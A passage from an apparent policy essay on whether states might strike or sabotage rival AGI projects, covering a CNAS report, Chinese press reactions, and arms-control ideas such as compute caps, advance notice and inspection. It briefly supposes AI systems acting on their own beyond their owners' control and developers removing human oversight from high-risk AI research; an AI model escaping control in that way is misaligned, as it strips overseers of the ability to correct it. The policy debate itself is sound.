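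Fearon's argument addresses only part of the motive to attack. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own, and nuclear weapons would not deter a system its owner no longer controlled. He also grants that AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, which would matter most in a crisis where each side already feared the other. And a leader who hasn't read Fearon, or doesn't believe him, may still attack. Mueller therefore advises the United States not to oversell AGI's military potential while it leads the race, though he notes that companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to oversell it.

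China may also not want to attack. Mueller suggests that its leaders could let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy what China needs and try to make better use of it. Bombing the source of the technology would defeat that plan.

### The CNAS report and a Chinese reply

In August 2026, Jacob Stokes of CNAS, a former White House official, raised the question of attack in a policy report on US-China competition. He divides the possible future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. He adds that the phases may blur together. He also doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, since its owner would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a reasonable cost.

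The attacks Stokes discusses as options include sabotage by infiltrators or hackers, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Missiles and bombs are "the final option", which he calls the most dangerous and the most likely to cause escalation. None of the report's nine recommendations is to strike, although TechRadar's headline makes it sound like a proposal. The closest are the exercise on when and how to intervene, better tracking of China's progress, and preparations to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. The report also recommends discussing AGI with China through diplomatic channels.

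But preparing for an attack can make it more likely. At an event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such actions, according to the Chinese-language news site 华侨网 in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026). That intelligence would help a president avoid a mistaken attack, but it would also make an attack easier to order. The site quotes William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, as saying that it would be extremely reckless to strike data centers because of how China might use them in future. It also notes that a think tank's report is not a decision by the American government.

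Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, was less careful about that distinction. It accused CNAS of advocating military strikes and called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stressed the think tank's ties to American officials and said such ideas could later become policy. It argued that the global digital order would collapse if any country could label another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat.

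Stokes recommended examining a strike in advance as a last resort, but the editorial exaggerated this into a plan. The editorial is still useful evidence of how a Chinese audience may hear an American discussion of thresholds. A government that announced an actual deadline would have even less control over how its rivals interpreted it.

### Agreed limits, notice and inspection

Governments could instead agree on what developers may do, warn each other before large steps, and let inspectors check. The main advantage is that a government that sees something worrying can investigate while it can still act. In the first example, the government could lose most of the possible delay by waiting six months for evidence. If inspectors could provide the same evidence in one month, and the possible delay fell only from 24 months to 23, waiting would be worth 0.5 × (0.6 × 23 − 5) = 4.4, twice as much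 as attacking at once.

Suppose two governments cap training runs at 10^27 FLOP and promise to notify each other when a run reaches half of that. On the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, the second half takes 145 days, which leaves plenty of time for questions. On 400,000 newer chips, it takes about two weeks. The agreement would therefore need to specify a minimum notice period as well as a number of FLOP, and governments would have to lower the cap as better methods let developers do more with less computation.

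Brundage thinks force might still have a role in enforcing such rules. He would start by giving those who comply access to technology and imposing economic penalties on those who don't. A coalition of complying states could threaten security measures in extreme cases, such as a developer removing human oversight from AI systems that do high-risk research. He distinguishes this from a preventive strike because the developer would have violated a well-defined standard. The distinction is real, but it depends on who decides whether a violation has occurred. If each government judges for itself, false alarms remain as dangerous as before.

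The usual argument that rivals can't restrain themselves compares AI development to a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* describes a version of this argument in order to criticize it. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with nothing, so each does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper uses these numbers only to rank the outcomes, but if we take them literally, we can calculate how reliable inspections would have to be. Suppose inspectors catch a cheater with probability p, and the other side then races too, which cuts the cheater's payoff to 2. Cheating is then worth 4 − 2p on average, which is less than the 3 from holding back if p is above 50 percent.

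Reaching even that level would be difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND volume, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military systems look alike and share the same technology, so any inspection detailed enough to tell them apart would also expose commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for example by requiring separate hardware or watermarks. This could help with weapons, but it wouldn't make it easier to detect a civilian company automating its own research.

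Some steps would be easier to monitor than others. Governments can already use satellites to check a large site's power, and Hendrycks and Khoja suggest verifying the location of chips and using AI to inspect data centers, which could help detect a large training run. Monitoring automated research would require people or trusted software inside the company. A ban on copying weights would be nearly useless because nobody could verify compliance.

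Inspection also gives potential attackers information about their targets. A list of clusters, their owners and their security arrangements would help a government avoid attacking the wrong project, but would also make it easier to attack the intended one. Builders would remember that Iran lost nuclear sites it had opened to inspectors, so they might accept notices and remote checks long before they let foreign officials into a building.

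Ferguson (2026), writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* in June, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement. But according to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders had discussed AI in Beijing the month before and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. A modest first use of such a channel would be to give advance notice of a very large cluster or training run, since neither government would have to admit inspectors or promise to stop building.
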